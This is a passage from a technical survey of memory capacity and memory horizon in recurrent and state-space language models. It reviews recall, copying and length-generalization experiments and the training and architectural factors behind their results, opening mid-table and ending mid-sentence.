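| Echo state network (2012) | 300 | 23 |
| Unitary network (2015) | 500 | 30 |
| Complex unitary network (2018) | 2,000 | 30 |
| Wave network (2026) | about 1,000 | 20 |
| Shift register (2026) | 250 | 30 |

A single 32-bit number can hold the content in any of these rows, so the tasks test horizon well but barely test the limits of memory capacity. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues make the same distinction, although their title includes the phrase "infinite context windows".

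Some newer benchmarks separate memory horizon from memory capacity. *CogScale* (2026) varies the waiting time, the number of symbols and the size of the alphabet in its copying task. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) uses one task to test whether error signals survive long sequences and another to test memory capacity. In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), the network has to copy 100 vectors of ten random numbers each, which is far more content than in any row of the table.

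### How many numbers a trained network retains

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured capacity with unusually thorough training. For each architecture and task, they tried hundreds to thousands of settings, such as learning rates and initial biases, and kept the best. In one test, the network received a single vector of 64 random numbers and had to output the same vector some steps later. Every architecture, including LSTMs and plain networks, reconstructed it almost perfectly if each layer had at least 64 units, and none did with fewer, which amounts to a capacity of one real number per unit. With 48 units, for example, a network would lose about a quarter of the variance.

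A second test measured how much the parameters could hold. The network had to memorize a random one-bit label for each of b random inputs. If it got a fraction p of them right, it had stored

b (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

bits. With 10,000 labels and 90% correct, that is about 5,300 bits. The best networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, and about 5 on average, so 10,000 parameters could hold roughly 50,000 random labels. These bits describe the training set, not the current sequence.

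Plain tanh networks had slightly more capacity per parameter than LSTMs. But they were much harder to train on two difficult tasks: counting parentheses in several streams at once and adding whole numbers written as text. With one layer, they eventually learned both. Collins and colleagues conclude that many published differences between recurrent architectures come from how easily they train, and their data support this well for the networks they tested.

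They also conclude that the capacity to remember inputs is not a practical bottleneck. This conclusion is less convincing because their main evidence from real text is average prediction error, which is a poor measure of memory. Storing one vector is also easier than storing a stream, where each new input can interfere with the old ones.

In *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to read a stream of 10 to 15 random numbers between 0 and 1 and output the p-th from last. Always answering 0.5 gives a mean absolute error of 0.25. A one-layer tanh network with n cells learned to return the n-th from last number very well, and for most positions its output was either nearly exact or little better than the constant guess. Networks with stacked layers remembered slightly less than one number per cell.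 LSTMs and GRUs did worse than plain networks, probably because training stopped too early. With five cells, an LSTM learned the same five positions as the plain network but needed much longer training.

In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a state of five cells has about 120 bits of precision. Three bits are enough to recall a number between 0 and 1 with a mean error of 0.03, so the state could in principle hold about 40 past inputs, but the trained network retained about five.

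To use the rest of that room, the network would have to round each input to one of eight values and pack the results into successive digits of its state. A decoder's output for the fifth digit would have to cycle through all eight values 4,096 times as the state moved across its range. A sum of a few tanh units can't produce such a jagged function. Gradient descent would also be unlikely to learn the rounding, because the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The trained networks instead behaved much like the linear networks in Jaeger's theory, where n units can recover at most n inputs perfectly.

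The experiment has two weaknesses. Illium and colleagues varied the sequence length so that the network would have to keep every number in memory. But with lengths of 10 to 15, the tenth from last is always one of the first six numbers. A network that counted its steps could store those six and ignore the rest. When the length was fixed at ten, a network with only two cells did learn to return the first number, so trained networks can find such shortcuts. The trials also covered positions up to the 20th from last, but the sequences had at most 15 numbers. The results are easiest to interpret for distances of up to ten.

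### Guessing, patience and pretraining

Some early delay tasks were easy enough to solve without learning. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that random weight guessing solved several of these tasks faster than the algorithms researchers had used the tasks to promote. Random weight guessing draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network, and repeats until a network solves the task.

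Guessing weights at random can solve some tasks with long delays. Suppose the first input is 1 or −1, all later inputs are 0, and the network has to report the first one at the end. A single unit s_t = tanh(w s_{t−1} + u x_t) holds the answer indefinitely whenever w is above 1 and u is positive. If both weights are random numbers between −10 and 10, about 22% of guesses satisfy this, whether the gap is 10 steps or 10,000. The delay makes the task hard for gradient descent but not for guessing. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber responded by using tasks such as adding, which need precise values that random guessing is unlikely to hit quickly.

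Failure on a delay task can be just as misleading, because it may only mean that training stopped too soon. *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (Kholodniak and Prokhorov, 2026) reports on 720 LSTMs and GRUs trained either to add numbers over 100 to 400 steps or to recall one of eight symbols after 30 to 250 steps. All 360 networks with chrono initialization, which sets the gates to the expected time scale, learned their task within 5,000 updates, compared with only 120 of the 360 with conventional gate settings.

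They then took 160 conventional runs from the shorter lengths, where some or all networks had failed, and allowed 20,000 updates, which raised the number of successes from 25 to 121. For adding over 200 steps, the number of LSTMs that succeeded rose from 0 to all 35. The time scale did not need to be exact, since 119 of 120 networks still learned when it was about four times too short or too long.

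Early error signals also predicted the outcome poorly. After 100 updates, the conventional GRU's sensitivity to its inputs faded about twice as fast per step as the LSTM's, on a logarithmic scale. Yet without added noise, the GRU learned the 400-step adding task in all five runs, while the LSTM learned it in none. Kholodniak and Prokhorov used small one-layer networks and a single learning rate, so the exact counts may not carry over to other settings.

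Because training has such a large effect, delay tasks are well suited to comparing training methods on one fixed network. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) compares several methods on a copying task, using a network of 128 tanh units. Methods that carried error signals back through time, or carried the influence of the parameters forward, solved the task, but methods that used only the current step did not. The network was the same each time, so a lack of memory capacity can't explain the difference.

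Pretraining had a similar effect on the Long Range Arena, a 2020 benchmark of six classification tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. When researchers trained every model from random parameters, S4 beat ordinary Transformers by a wide margin, and many people took this as evidence of better long-range memory. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained the models to reconstruct missing parts of the inputs, using only the benchmark's own data. Ordinary Transformers then matched S4. The Transformers' cache had always contained the whole input, so a shortage of memory could not have caused the original gap. Pretraining also made most of S4's specially designed initialization unnecessary.

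## Experiments with recall and copying tasks

Unlike most delay tasks, recall and copying tasks let experimenters increase the amount of content as well as the delay.

In multi-query associative recall, a network reads a list of key-value pairs and must later output the right value each time a key reappears. Here is a short sequence in the format that Lindqvist and Orvieto use, with dashes for filler:

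| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | d | 4 | a | 7 | f | 2 | – | – | a | – | d | f |
| Required output | | | | | | | | | 7 | | 4 | 2 |

The pairings are random and change with every sequence.

Adding key-value pairs to a recall task tests memory capacity. With 4,096 possible values, each value carries 12 bits, so ten pairs require at least 120 bits and a thousand pairs at least 12,000. Adding filler between the pairs and the queries tests the memory horizon. In a model with decay, even a single stored pair fades as the filler gets longer.

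Recall tasks don't separate capacity from horizon perfectly, because most recurrent models also write something to their state when they read filler. If the filler repeats, the delta rule mostly overwrites its own earlier entries, while linear attention without the delta rule keeps adding to them. Lindqvist and Orvieto saw this effect in language models that had to find a number hidden in a repeated sentence. Their delta-rule models succeeded at least 87% of the time at every length, while gated linear attention fell from 10% at about 2,000 tokens to 0% at about 8,000. Many experiments also lengthen the sequence as they add pairs, which tests capacity and horizon together.

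In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) varied only the amount of filler. A small delta-rule network read 32 pairs in 224 tokens, followed by repeated filler and a query. It chose the right value out of the 32 at least 99.8% of the time, whether the query came after 454 tokens or 1,798. Larson notes that this shows the network can retain the pairs through filler, but doesn't show that it would retain them after reading new pairs.

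In string copying, the network reads a string of tokens and then must reproduce it in order. Researchers often score it with teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct previous token at each step even if its own output was wrong, so one mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the copy. The score is the share of tokens the network gets right.

Small choices in the design of a recall task can let a network score well without recall. If each of eight keys appears exactly once as a query and the network sees the earlier answers, it can guess by elimination, with a 1/8 chance of being right on the first query, 1/7 on the second and so on, for an average of 34%. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by letting queries repeat and hiding the earlier answers, which would otherwise reveal the value when a query repeats.

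### The recall gap in language models

Multi-query recall began as an attempt to explain why language models with attention had lower perplexity than those with gated convolutions. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found differences of up to 2.1 points between the two types. They then picked out tokens that complete a two-token sequence from earlier in the same text, such as "Rice" the second time "Tim Rice" appears. They excluded sequences that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorized those. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap on average. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed a gated convolution model 20 times its size.

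Another experiment gives better evidence that recall causes the gap. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolutional model of about 360 million parameters, but applied them only to tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the 1.98 of a full attention model. When they applied the layers to randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity on the recall tokens was 6.17.

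Gated convolutions had solved earlier recall tests perfectly, but those tests had a single query at the end and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a version with many queries and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved it at every sequence length up to 512. Gated convolutions scored above 90% only when they were at least as wide as the sequence was long. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues found that Transformers also did better than state-space models at copying.

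These results fit the theory that a fixed-size state limits recall, but they don't measure the limit. Widening a recurrent model usually enlarges its state and adds parameters, so either change could have caused the improvement.

### One pair for every 32 numbers

Lindqvist and Orvieto varied state size and parameter count separately. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in their state, whether the state had 256, 1,024 or 4,096 numbers. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs increased, as expected if stored pairs interfere with each other. At a fixed state size, changing the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference, as did changing the number of heads that divided the state from 1 to 16. The largest departures from these patterns were in narrow models with the largest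 state and in some lopsided layouts with few heads.

With a vocabulary of 32,768, the models needed about 36 state numbers per pair. At that rate, a layer with 131,072 state numbers, the size in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, should retrieve about 3,600 pairs. To test this, they trained single layers of that size and gradually raised the number of pairs to 4,096, in a context of about 16,000 tokens. The delta-rule layer (DeltaNet) retrieved 3,442 pairs, close to the prediction, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018, somewhat fewer than predicted.

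The copying task gave almost the same ratio, about one random token for every 30 state numbers. The researchers froze the state while the network reproduced the string, so new writes could not damage what it had stored. They then trained single layers with 131,072 state numbers to copy 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Update rule | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 |
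| Delta rule | 3,701 |
| Delta rule, one decay rate per head | 3,605 |
| Linear attention, one decay rate per head | 3,428 |
| Linear attention, one decay rate per matrix row | 2,738 |
| Delta rule, one decay rate per matrix row | 1,988 |

All six layers had the same state size, but the last one copied only about half as many tokens as the best. In that layer, 44% of the matrix rows had a half-life of less than one token, so they could store almost nothing. Nearly all the other rows barely decayed. When the researchers set every decay rate to 1 without retraining, accuracy dropped from 48.5% to 0.4%, because the layer had learned to rely on the rapid decay. The researchers did only one training run per rule, so the small differences near the top of the table may not mean much.

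The best of these results are still far below the counting bound. At sixteen bits per number, 32 numbers hold 512 bits, while a value chosen at random from 4,096 possibilities carries 12 bits, so the models needed about 43 times the minimum number of bits. In the large recall test, the 3,442 values carry at most about 52,000 bits, or 2.5% of the 2.1 million bits in the state.

Most of this shortfall seems to come from interference between the stored pairs. Koren and colleagues' theory models this interference and gives 39 numbers per pair for near-perfect recall at a vocabulary of 8,192. One pair per 32 numbers is therefore a good rule of thumb for this type of memory, but it isn't a limit on every network with a state of that size.

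### Training language models to use their capacity

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models with about 340 million parameters on about 15 billion tokens. They compared four recurrent models with softmax attention on web text held out from training. The table shows how much higher the recurrent models' loss was than that of softmax attention, in nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

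| Tokens | Extra loss of the recurrent models |
|---|---|
| Completing a rare two-token sequence last seen 512 or more tokens back | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Completing one last seen up to 511 tokens back | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| All other tokens | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The gap between the recurrent models and softmax attention was widest when a rare word reappeared far from its earlier occurrence and followed the same token as before. In this case, the recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so softmax attention typically gave the right token about twice the probability. When the rare word followed a different token, their loss was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher. The recurrent models were therefore weakest at exact lookup over long distances.

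Insufficient memory capacity is an unlikely explanation, since a single layer can learn to retrieve 3,442 pairs and these models had 20 layers, although a language model also uses its state for other things. The copying tests also suggest that training is the bigger problem. Before any special training, softmax attention copied passages of 2,048 tokens with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 56% for the delta-rule model. The copying fine-tuning described in the first section corrected the delta-rule model's low accuracy, and further training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384 tokens.

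Training only on copying damages a model's general ability to predict text, so Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for milder changes. The first copies short passages, averaging 64 tokens, to a later point in the same training text. When they aimed for 10% copied text, the share of tokens that complete a rare repeated sequence rose from 1.7% to 2.9%.

The second change gives more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. The training program scores each token twice, once with the full context and once with a short one of at most 512 tokens, and calculates

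Δ = log p_full − log p_short

If Δ is above 1, the token's weight in the loss becomes e^Δ, capped at 5. All other tokens, and any with fewer than 128 tokens of short context, keep a weight of 1. For example, if the full context raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the token counts four times as much. The program then divides by the total weight, so the average stays at 1. This method only strengthens recall the model already has. If the model can't yet use a distant cue, the token's probability is about the same with the short and full contexts, so it gets no extra weight.

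The next table shows the results for KDA, a delta-rule model with a separate decay rate for each matrix row, and for softmax attention. In the extraction tests, the model has to find a named detail in a document.

| Model | Training | Extraction (%) | Question answering (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | standard | 21.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| KDA | both changes in the last 20% | 39.1 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
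| KDA | both changes throughout | 48.9 | 36.2 | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention | standard | 52.1 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Softmax attention | both changes in the last 20% | 65.4 | 36.1 | 32.8 |

KDA's extraction score more than doubled with no change in architecture or state size, but its perplexity rose by about two points. The gains were less reliable in tests where a model had to find a number hidden in natural text. The score of Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent model, fell from 72% to 4% with one prompt format and rose from 62% to 88% with another.

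Lindqvist and Orvieto report that the two changes together close the long-distance recall gap, which is true if the comparison is with softmax attention after standard training. But softmax attention also benefits from the changes. When they are applied to both, the recurrent models' extra loss on distant rare sequences falls from 0.33–0.56 nats to 0.22–0.34, a reduction of 29% to 40%. Better training therefore removes about a third of the gap, and the rest could come from the architecture or from training that is still not good enough.

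### Enlarging the state

If a matrix memory needs about 32 numbers per pair, enlarging the state is another way to improve recall. Widening a layer does this but adds parameters and computation, so researchers have looked for more efficient methods.

Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, store each value under two keys instead of one. The state then becomes a three-dimensional block of numbers, and without decay or the delta rule a query pair q, q′ retrieves

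o_t = Σ_i (q_t·k_i)(q′_t·k′_i) v_i

A stored value interferes only if both of its keys resemble the queries. If each key has an overlap of 0.3 with its query, the unwanted value is retrieved at 0.09 of its strength, instead of 0.3 with a single key. With a first key of 16 numbers and a second of E numbers, the state is E times larger and can hold 16E mutually orthogonal key combinations instead of 16. In a small recall test, each doubling of E roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could store. At E = 16, the model stored about 16 times as many pairs with only 8% more parameters outside the embeddings.

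The improvement was much smaller in language models. Sieberling and colleagues trained each model, of about 380 million parameters, three times and averaged the results. Recall is the mean score on six tests, and perplexity is measured at positions 16,000 to 64,000 in long books.

| Model | State | Recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 6.3 MB | 26.2 | 14.15 |
| Gated DeltaNet with larger heads | 25.2 MB | 28.5 | 14.24 |
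| Triadic Gated DeltaNet, E = 4 | 25.2 MB | 31.1 | 13.79 |
| Transformer | 12.6 MB per 1,000 tokens | 41.6 | 13.92 |

The triadic model used the extra state better than larger heads did, but quadrupling the state closed only about a third of the recall gap to the Transformer. The triadic model scored ten points lower than the Transformer on recall even though it predicted distant positions in books slightly better, so perplexity alone would not have shown this gap in recall.

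Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Delta Memory*, enlarge the state by a factor of hundreds or thousands. They replace the matrix with a table of N slots, of which each token reads 64 and writes 64, so the cost of reading and writing doesn't depend on N. To choose the slots for writing, the model does the following:

1. It computes two lists of √N scores from the current token.
2. It gives each slot a total, which is one score from the first list plus one from the second. A million slots therefore need only 2,000 scores.
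3. It applies decay and the delta rule to the 64 slots with the highest totals and leaves the rest unchanged.

A pair in an unselected slot doesn't fade, so the table-based model can extend the memory horizon as well as the capacity. At 8 billion parameters, its state holds 7.96 billion numbers, compared with 2.2 million for Gated DeltaNet. Both are hybrids in which three of every four layers use attention over the latest 128 tokens. On RULER, a collection of tests with contexts of roughly 4,000 to 131,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 34.3%, the table-based model 50.3% and full attention 61.3%. On the hardest test with many competing keys, they scored 0.1%, 1.2% and 29.8%, respectively.

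Part of the gain comes from general knowledge that training puts in the table before the model reads anything, rather than from storing the current text. Cabannes and colleagues measured this effect with models of 1.4 billion parameters. On RULER, Gated DeltaNet averaged 20.1%, while the new model averaged 28.0% with an empty initial table and 31.4% with a trained one. About 70% of the improvement over Gated DeltaNet therefore remained without the trained contents.

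In models of about 0.8 billion parameters, enlarging the table sixteenfold, from 42 million to 679 million numbers, raised the RULER average only from 20.2% to 21.5%. In a separate test with many keys, making the keys as distinct as possible improved accuracy about tenfold at the same table size, evidently because fewer keys competed for the same slots. With the keys held fixed, larger tables still did better, so both table size and the choice of slots matter. The table also slows training because it doesn't fit in a chip's fastest memory. At 8 billion parameters, a training step took 16% longer than for Gated DeltaNet.

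Dennis and colleagues also use a table, but each head reads and writes a single cell, selected from 4,096 by the signs of 12 numbers. With 22 heads, their one-layer model recalled up to 512 pairs perfectly, while linear attention fell to 34%. The models had the same number of parameters, but the full table holds about 2.9 million numbers and the linear-attention state holds 8,448. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of addressing can work, but not that it stores more per number.

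### Failed runs and full states

A low recall score can mean that the state is full or that training went wrong. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, ran more than 3,000 training runs and found that training was to blame surprisingly often. Two-layer attention models learned multi-query recall over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba scored almost perfectly only within a narrow range and near zero at most other rates. Arora and colleagues had tried four learning rates for each architecture, too far apart to find such a range reliably. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested was impossible. Hyena, a gated convolution model, still performed worse than attention when it was narrow.

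Of the newer recurrent models compared, only DeltaNet tolerated different learning rates about as well as attention did. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest this is because its update has no decay rate to weaken the training signal.

They also repeated the copying comparison between Transformers and Mamba:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
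| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

The state of a Mamba layer normally grows in proportion to its width. If the other settings were equal, the 24-layer model had about 45% more numbers in its total state than the wide 12-layer model, so a smaller state can't explain why it copied far less. A state spread over more layers may be harder to use, or the deeper model may be harder to train.

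An attention model can also fail while holding all the information it needs. One with a single layer scored only 2% on recall even though its cache contained every key-value pair, and widening the model didn't help. A key and its value are separate tokens, so one layer usually has to link them before another can look them up. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution to do the linking, one layer of attention reached 99%. One-layer Mamba scored 98% even without its convolution, unlike the simplified version that Koren and colleagues studied.

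Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. This is too strong as a general claim because the counting bounds still apply to any fixed-size state. But their experiments show that many published failures happened well below those bounds.

The Transformers in Larson's study never learned to recall 32 pairs in 33 runs across 11 settings, including models with 44.6 million parameters and runs of 60,000 steps. Average scores for each setting were between 2.8% and 3.5%, close to the 3.1% expected from random guessing. A Transformer with a full cache has more than enough memory for 32 pairs, so the training must have been at fault, although Larson could not find the cause. The delta-rule network also failed when the number of pairs rose to 48, but it had only a quarter of the usual training, and one of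 its two memory matrices alone should hold about 128 pairs by the one-in-32 rule. Larson sensibly draws no conclusion about capacity from this failure, or about the relative efficiency of the two architectures.

The pattern of errors can help to tell the two explanations apart. In the experiments by Dennis and colleagues, linear attention retrieved about 167 of 256 pairs and 174 of 512. The number of correct answers stayed almost constant when the number of pairs doubled, as it should if the state is full. A state-space model with the same state size recalled 99% of 32 pairs but was at chance with 64. If it had only run out of room, it should still have recalled about 32 of the 64, or 50%.

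Dennis and colleagues suggest that this type of model fails because it lacks an explicit operation for binding a key to its value. But they trained every model with one learning rate and one random seed, and Okpekpe and Orvieto got near-perfect recall from one layer of Mamba, on which the failing model was based. An unsuitable learning rate is therefore at least as likely to explain the failure.

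## Experiments on training for long sequences

A recurrent model has a fixed-size state and uses the same amount of computation at each step, so a user can run it on a text a hundred times longer than any it was trained on. Length generalization means that the model still works on such texts. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) sets a strict standard for this, requiring that after the model reaches its lowest perplexity within the training length, its perplexity is no higher at any later position.

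A constant amount of computation per step does not guarantee that a network will work on sequences longer than those it was trained on, even if the update is stable. Suppose a unit's state starts at 0, and each step multiplies it by 0.9999 and then adds 1. The state can never exceed 10,000, but it approaches that value slowly, reaching about 1,850 after 2,048 steps, 5,590 after 8,192 and 9,620 after 32,768. If the training sequences were at most 2,048 steps long, the rest of the network never received a value as large as 5,590 during training, and its response to one is unknown.

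Attention models also have trouble beyond their training length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) attributes this to unfamiliar position codes and to more keys competing for each query's attention. Recurrent models can perform better. In *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), language models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens all found a passkey hidden in a text almost perfectly within that length. At about 2,000 tokens, the attention model found 12% of the passkeys, a hybrid 53% and Mamba 76%. At 16,000 tokens, the attention model found none and Mamba 22%.

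### Unexplored states

Training normally starts each sequence from a state of zeros, so a model is trained only on the states that arise within one training length of that start. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that models overfit to these states and fail when a longer text produces different ones. They call this the unexplored states hypothesis.

In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between token 2,048, where its training sequences ended, and token 8,192. Overfitting would also explain why the failure appeared only after extended training. An 85-million-parameter model trained on 1,024-token sequences began to fail on longer texts only after processing more than 7.5 times the data usually recommended for its size.

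The researchers also removed the beginning of a long text and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In models that failed to generalize, the probabilities changed a lot, even when the removed tokens were thousands of steps back. These models had a long memory horizon, but it harmed their predictions.

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training on realistic ones should fix it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained public Mamba-2 models, originally trained on 2,048-token sequences, for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training. They tried four kinds of starting state.

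| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | slight improvement | failed | failed |
| Random noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | large improvement | large improvement | failed |
| Final state of an unrelated sequence | worked to 32,000 tokens | worked to 32,000 tokens | worked to 32,000 tokens |
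| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | worked to 32,000 tokens | worked to 32,000 tokens | worked to 32,000 tokens |

Matched noise has the right average size, but its numbers are independent of each other. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that it imitates a large model's real states poorly because the numbers in those states depend strongly on each other.

The method in the third row is state passing. It works as follows:

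1. The program runs a batch of sequences and saves each one's final state.
2. It draws a new batch of unrelated sequences.
3. It starts each new sequence from a saved state, or from zeros with a probability of 10%.
4. It computes the loss on the new sequence and updates the parameters, without sending error signals back into the sequence that produced the saved state.
5. It saves the new final states and repeats.

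Because the saved states pass from batch to batch, they can reflect far more than 2,048 tokens. With a 10% chance of a reset, a starting state has on average passed through nine earlier sequences, or about 18,000 tokens. Once the process has run for a while, about a fifth of the sequences end in a state that has processed at least 32,768 tokens. Success at 32,000 tokens is therefore partly due to training on states that had processed that many. With 500 steps of extra training, however, the benefit extended to 128,000 tokens, and only about one training sequence in 800 would end in a state that had processed that many.

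The inherited state contains nothing useful about the new text, so state passing directly rewards a model only for tolerating old content. A model could meet the perplexity standard while ignoring everything more than 2,048 tokens back. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore ran tests that require distant information. After fine-tuning with matched noise on 2,048-token sequences, the 780-million-parameter model found passkeys perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. A small model trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of the characters right on 300-token strings without state passing, and 47% with it. The state was the same size in both cases, so the model trained without state passing was using its storage poorly.

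### States too large to learn forgetting

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the same kind of failure to a lack of forgetting. They found that Mamba-2 models retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but most did poorly beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was near the end. Forgetting old content would not alone explain why the models missed recent passkeys.

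The decay rates were close to 1. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads that Chen and colleagues plotted kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the half-life would be about 1.9 million tokens. As the text gets longer, the retained entries interfere with each other and eventually disrupt the retrieval of new ones, which researchers call state collapse.

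Two changes made without any training reduced the damage. The first multiplied every decay rate by 0.9999, which caps the half-life at about 6,900 tokens, and weakened new writes by a quarter. The second subtracted old content exactly. In Mamba-2, the contribution of everything up to r tokens ago is the state from that time multiplied by all the decay rates since. Subtracting it leaves

h_t − (α_{t−r+1} ⋯ α_t) h_{t−r}

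which is the state the same writes would have produced from an empty start r tokens ago. This requires keeping the old state as well.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models never learned to forget because their states were large enough to hold a whole training sequence. When they trained a model on 512-token sequences, early versions retrieved passkeys well beyond that length. Later versions were better at this within 512 tokens but worse beyond them.

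The argument predicts that a larger state needs longer training sequences. To test this, they fed models a million tokens and counted a run as a success if its loss never exceeded twice the highest loss within the training length. The shortest training length that worked, in thousands of tokens, was close to

5.17 N − 4.47

where N is the state size in millions of numbers. A state of 12.9 million numbers therefore needed sequences of about 62,000 tokens. The formula is only a rough guide. It gives a negative length for the smallest model in the study, and about 95,000 tokens for a model with 780 million parameters, which still generalized poorly at training lengths below 128,000.

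*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) supports the general idea with a theoretical analysis of retrieval. Weak decay makes retrieval easier to learn on short texts, but on long ones irrelevant tokens accumulate until they obscure the signal. Strong decay prevents this, but the model can then retrieve only information close to the query, and training on short texts may stall for a long time.

The state-passing results seem to conflict with the need for long training sequences, but it is hard to say how far. With state passing, 100 steps at 2,048 tokens were enough for much longer texts. The training in *Stuffed Mamba* also carried states forward, across 12 sequences by default, but still failed below the threshold. The two groups used different tests, one requiring stability to a million tokens and the other to 32,000 or 128,000. They also disagree about the original training length of the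 public models they both started from, which Chen and colleagues give as 8,000 tokens and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu as 2,048.

### Growth from the update itself

A state can also grow because the update amplifies what is already there. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *KDA+*, found this in Gated DeltaNet-2, a delta-rule model with a separate erase strength for each coordinate of the key. Without new writes, and leaving out decay, its update is

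S_t = (I − k_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)^T) S_{t−1}

where b_t holds the erase strengths and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model looks up old content with the vector b_t ⊙ k_t but makes the correction along k_t. If the two point in different directions, erasing one component can add to another.

For example, with k = (2, 1)/√5 and b = (0.2, 0.8), the matrix is

[0.84 −0.32; −0.08 0.84]

The matrix can stretch some vectors by about 5%, even though its eigenvalues, 1 and 0.68, do not exceed 1. Swapping the two coordinates of k and b gives a second permitted matrix, the transpose of the first. If the model alternates between them, each turns the state towards the direction that the other stretches. Even with a decay rate of 0.99, every pair of steps can enlarge the state by 7.8%. At that rate, a state of size 1 would exceed the largest standard 32-bit number after about 2,400 steps, even with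 no new writes.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 1.6 billion parameters on sequences of 65,536 tokens. Three of eight pretraining runs failed numerically, as did four of eight runs that started from random parameters and trained on question answering. They replayed one failed run and found that its state overflowed at token 52,736. In a second replay, they removed all writes after the first 64 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet-2 state kept growing, while the states of two related models with symmetric erasing faded.

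Neither unusually long text nor a lack of long training sequences can explain the overflow, because it occurred within the training length. A normal loss did not rule out the problem. One run finished even though a number in its state had reached 3 × 10³⁶. In the failed run, nearly all of the state's variation had collapsed into one direction well before the overflow, which would leave little room for separate memories.

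The remedy, KDA+, uses √b_t ⊙ k_t both to look up content and to correct it. This makes the erase matrix symmetric and keeps it from enlarging the state. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, purely recurrent models scored 11.6% with KDA+ and 4.8% with Gated DeltaNet-2. KDA, an older symmetric model, scored 10.0%, so most of KDA+'s gain over Gated DeltaNet-2 came with symmetric erasing in general. The comparison used one training run per model.

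Keeping the numbers finite may not be enough. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SANE*, ran a 0.4-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model, trained on 4,096 tokens, on a text of 100 million. A few parts of the state grew enormously while most stayed small, and the model overflowed after about 20 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned versions that squeeze every number in the state into a limited range after each block of 16 tokens, using

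S ← τ tanh(S/τ)

All versions stayed finite, but their accuracy on mathematics problems after the 100 million tokens depended on how tight the limit was.

| Setting that scales the limit τ | Accuracy without earlier text (%) | Accuracy after 100 million tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 43.5 | 33.5 |
| 7 | 43.9 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 44.1 | 0.2 |

The problems did not depend on the earlier text, so the loss of accuracy can't be due to forgotten facts. With a loose limit, the state was numerically safe, but the model could no longer use it.

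### Telling the explanations apart

Several of the experiments above fit more than one explanation. Subtracting old content from Mamba-2's state removes interference, but it also returns the state to the range seen in training. State passing exposes a model to unfamiliar states, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that it also changed how the model updates its state. After training with state passing, the state's statistics hardly changed beyond 2,048 tokens and distant text had less influence, as one would expect if the model had learned to forget.

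More decisive tests would change one part of a failing model at a time:

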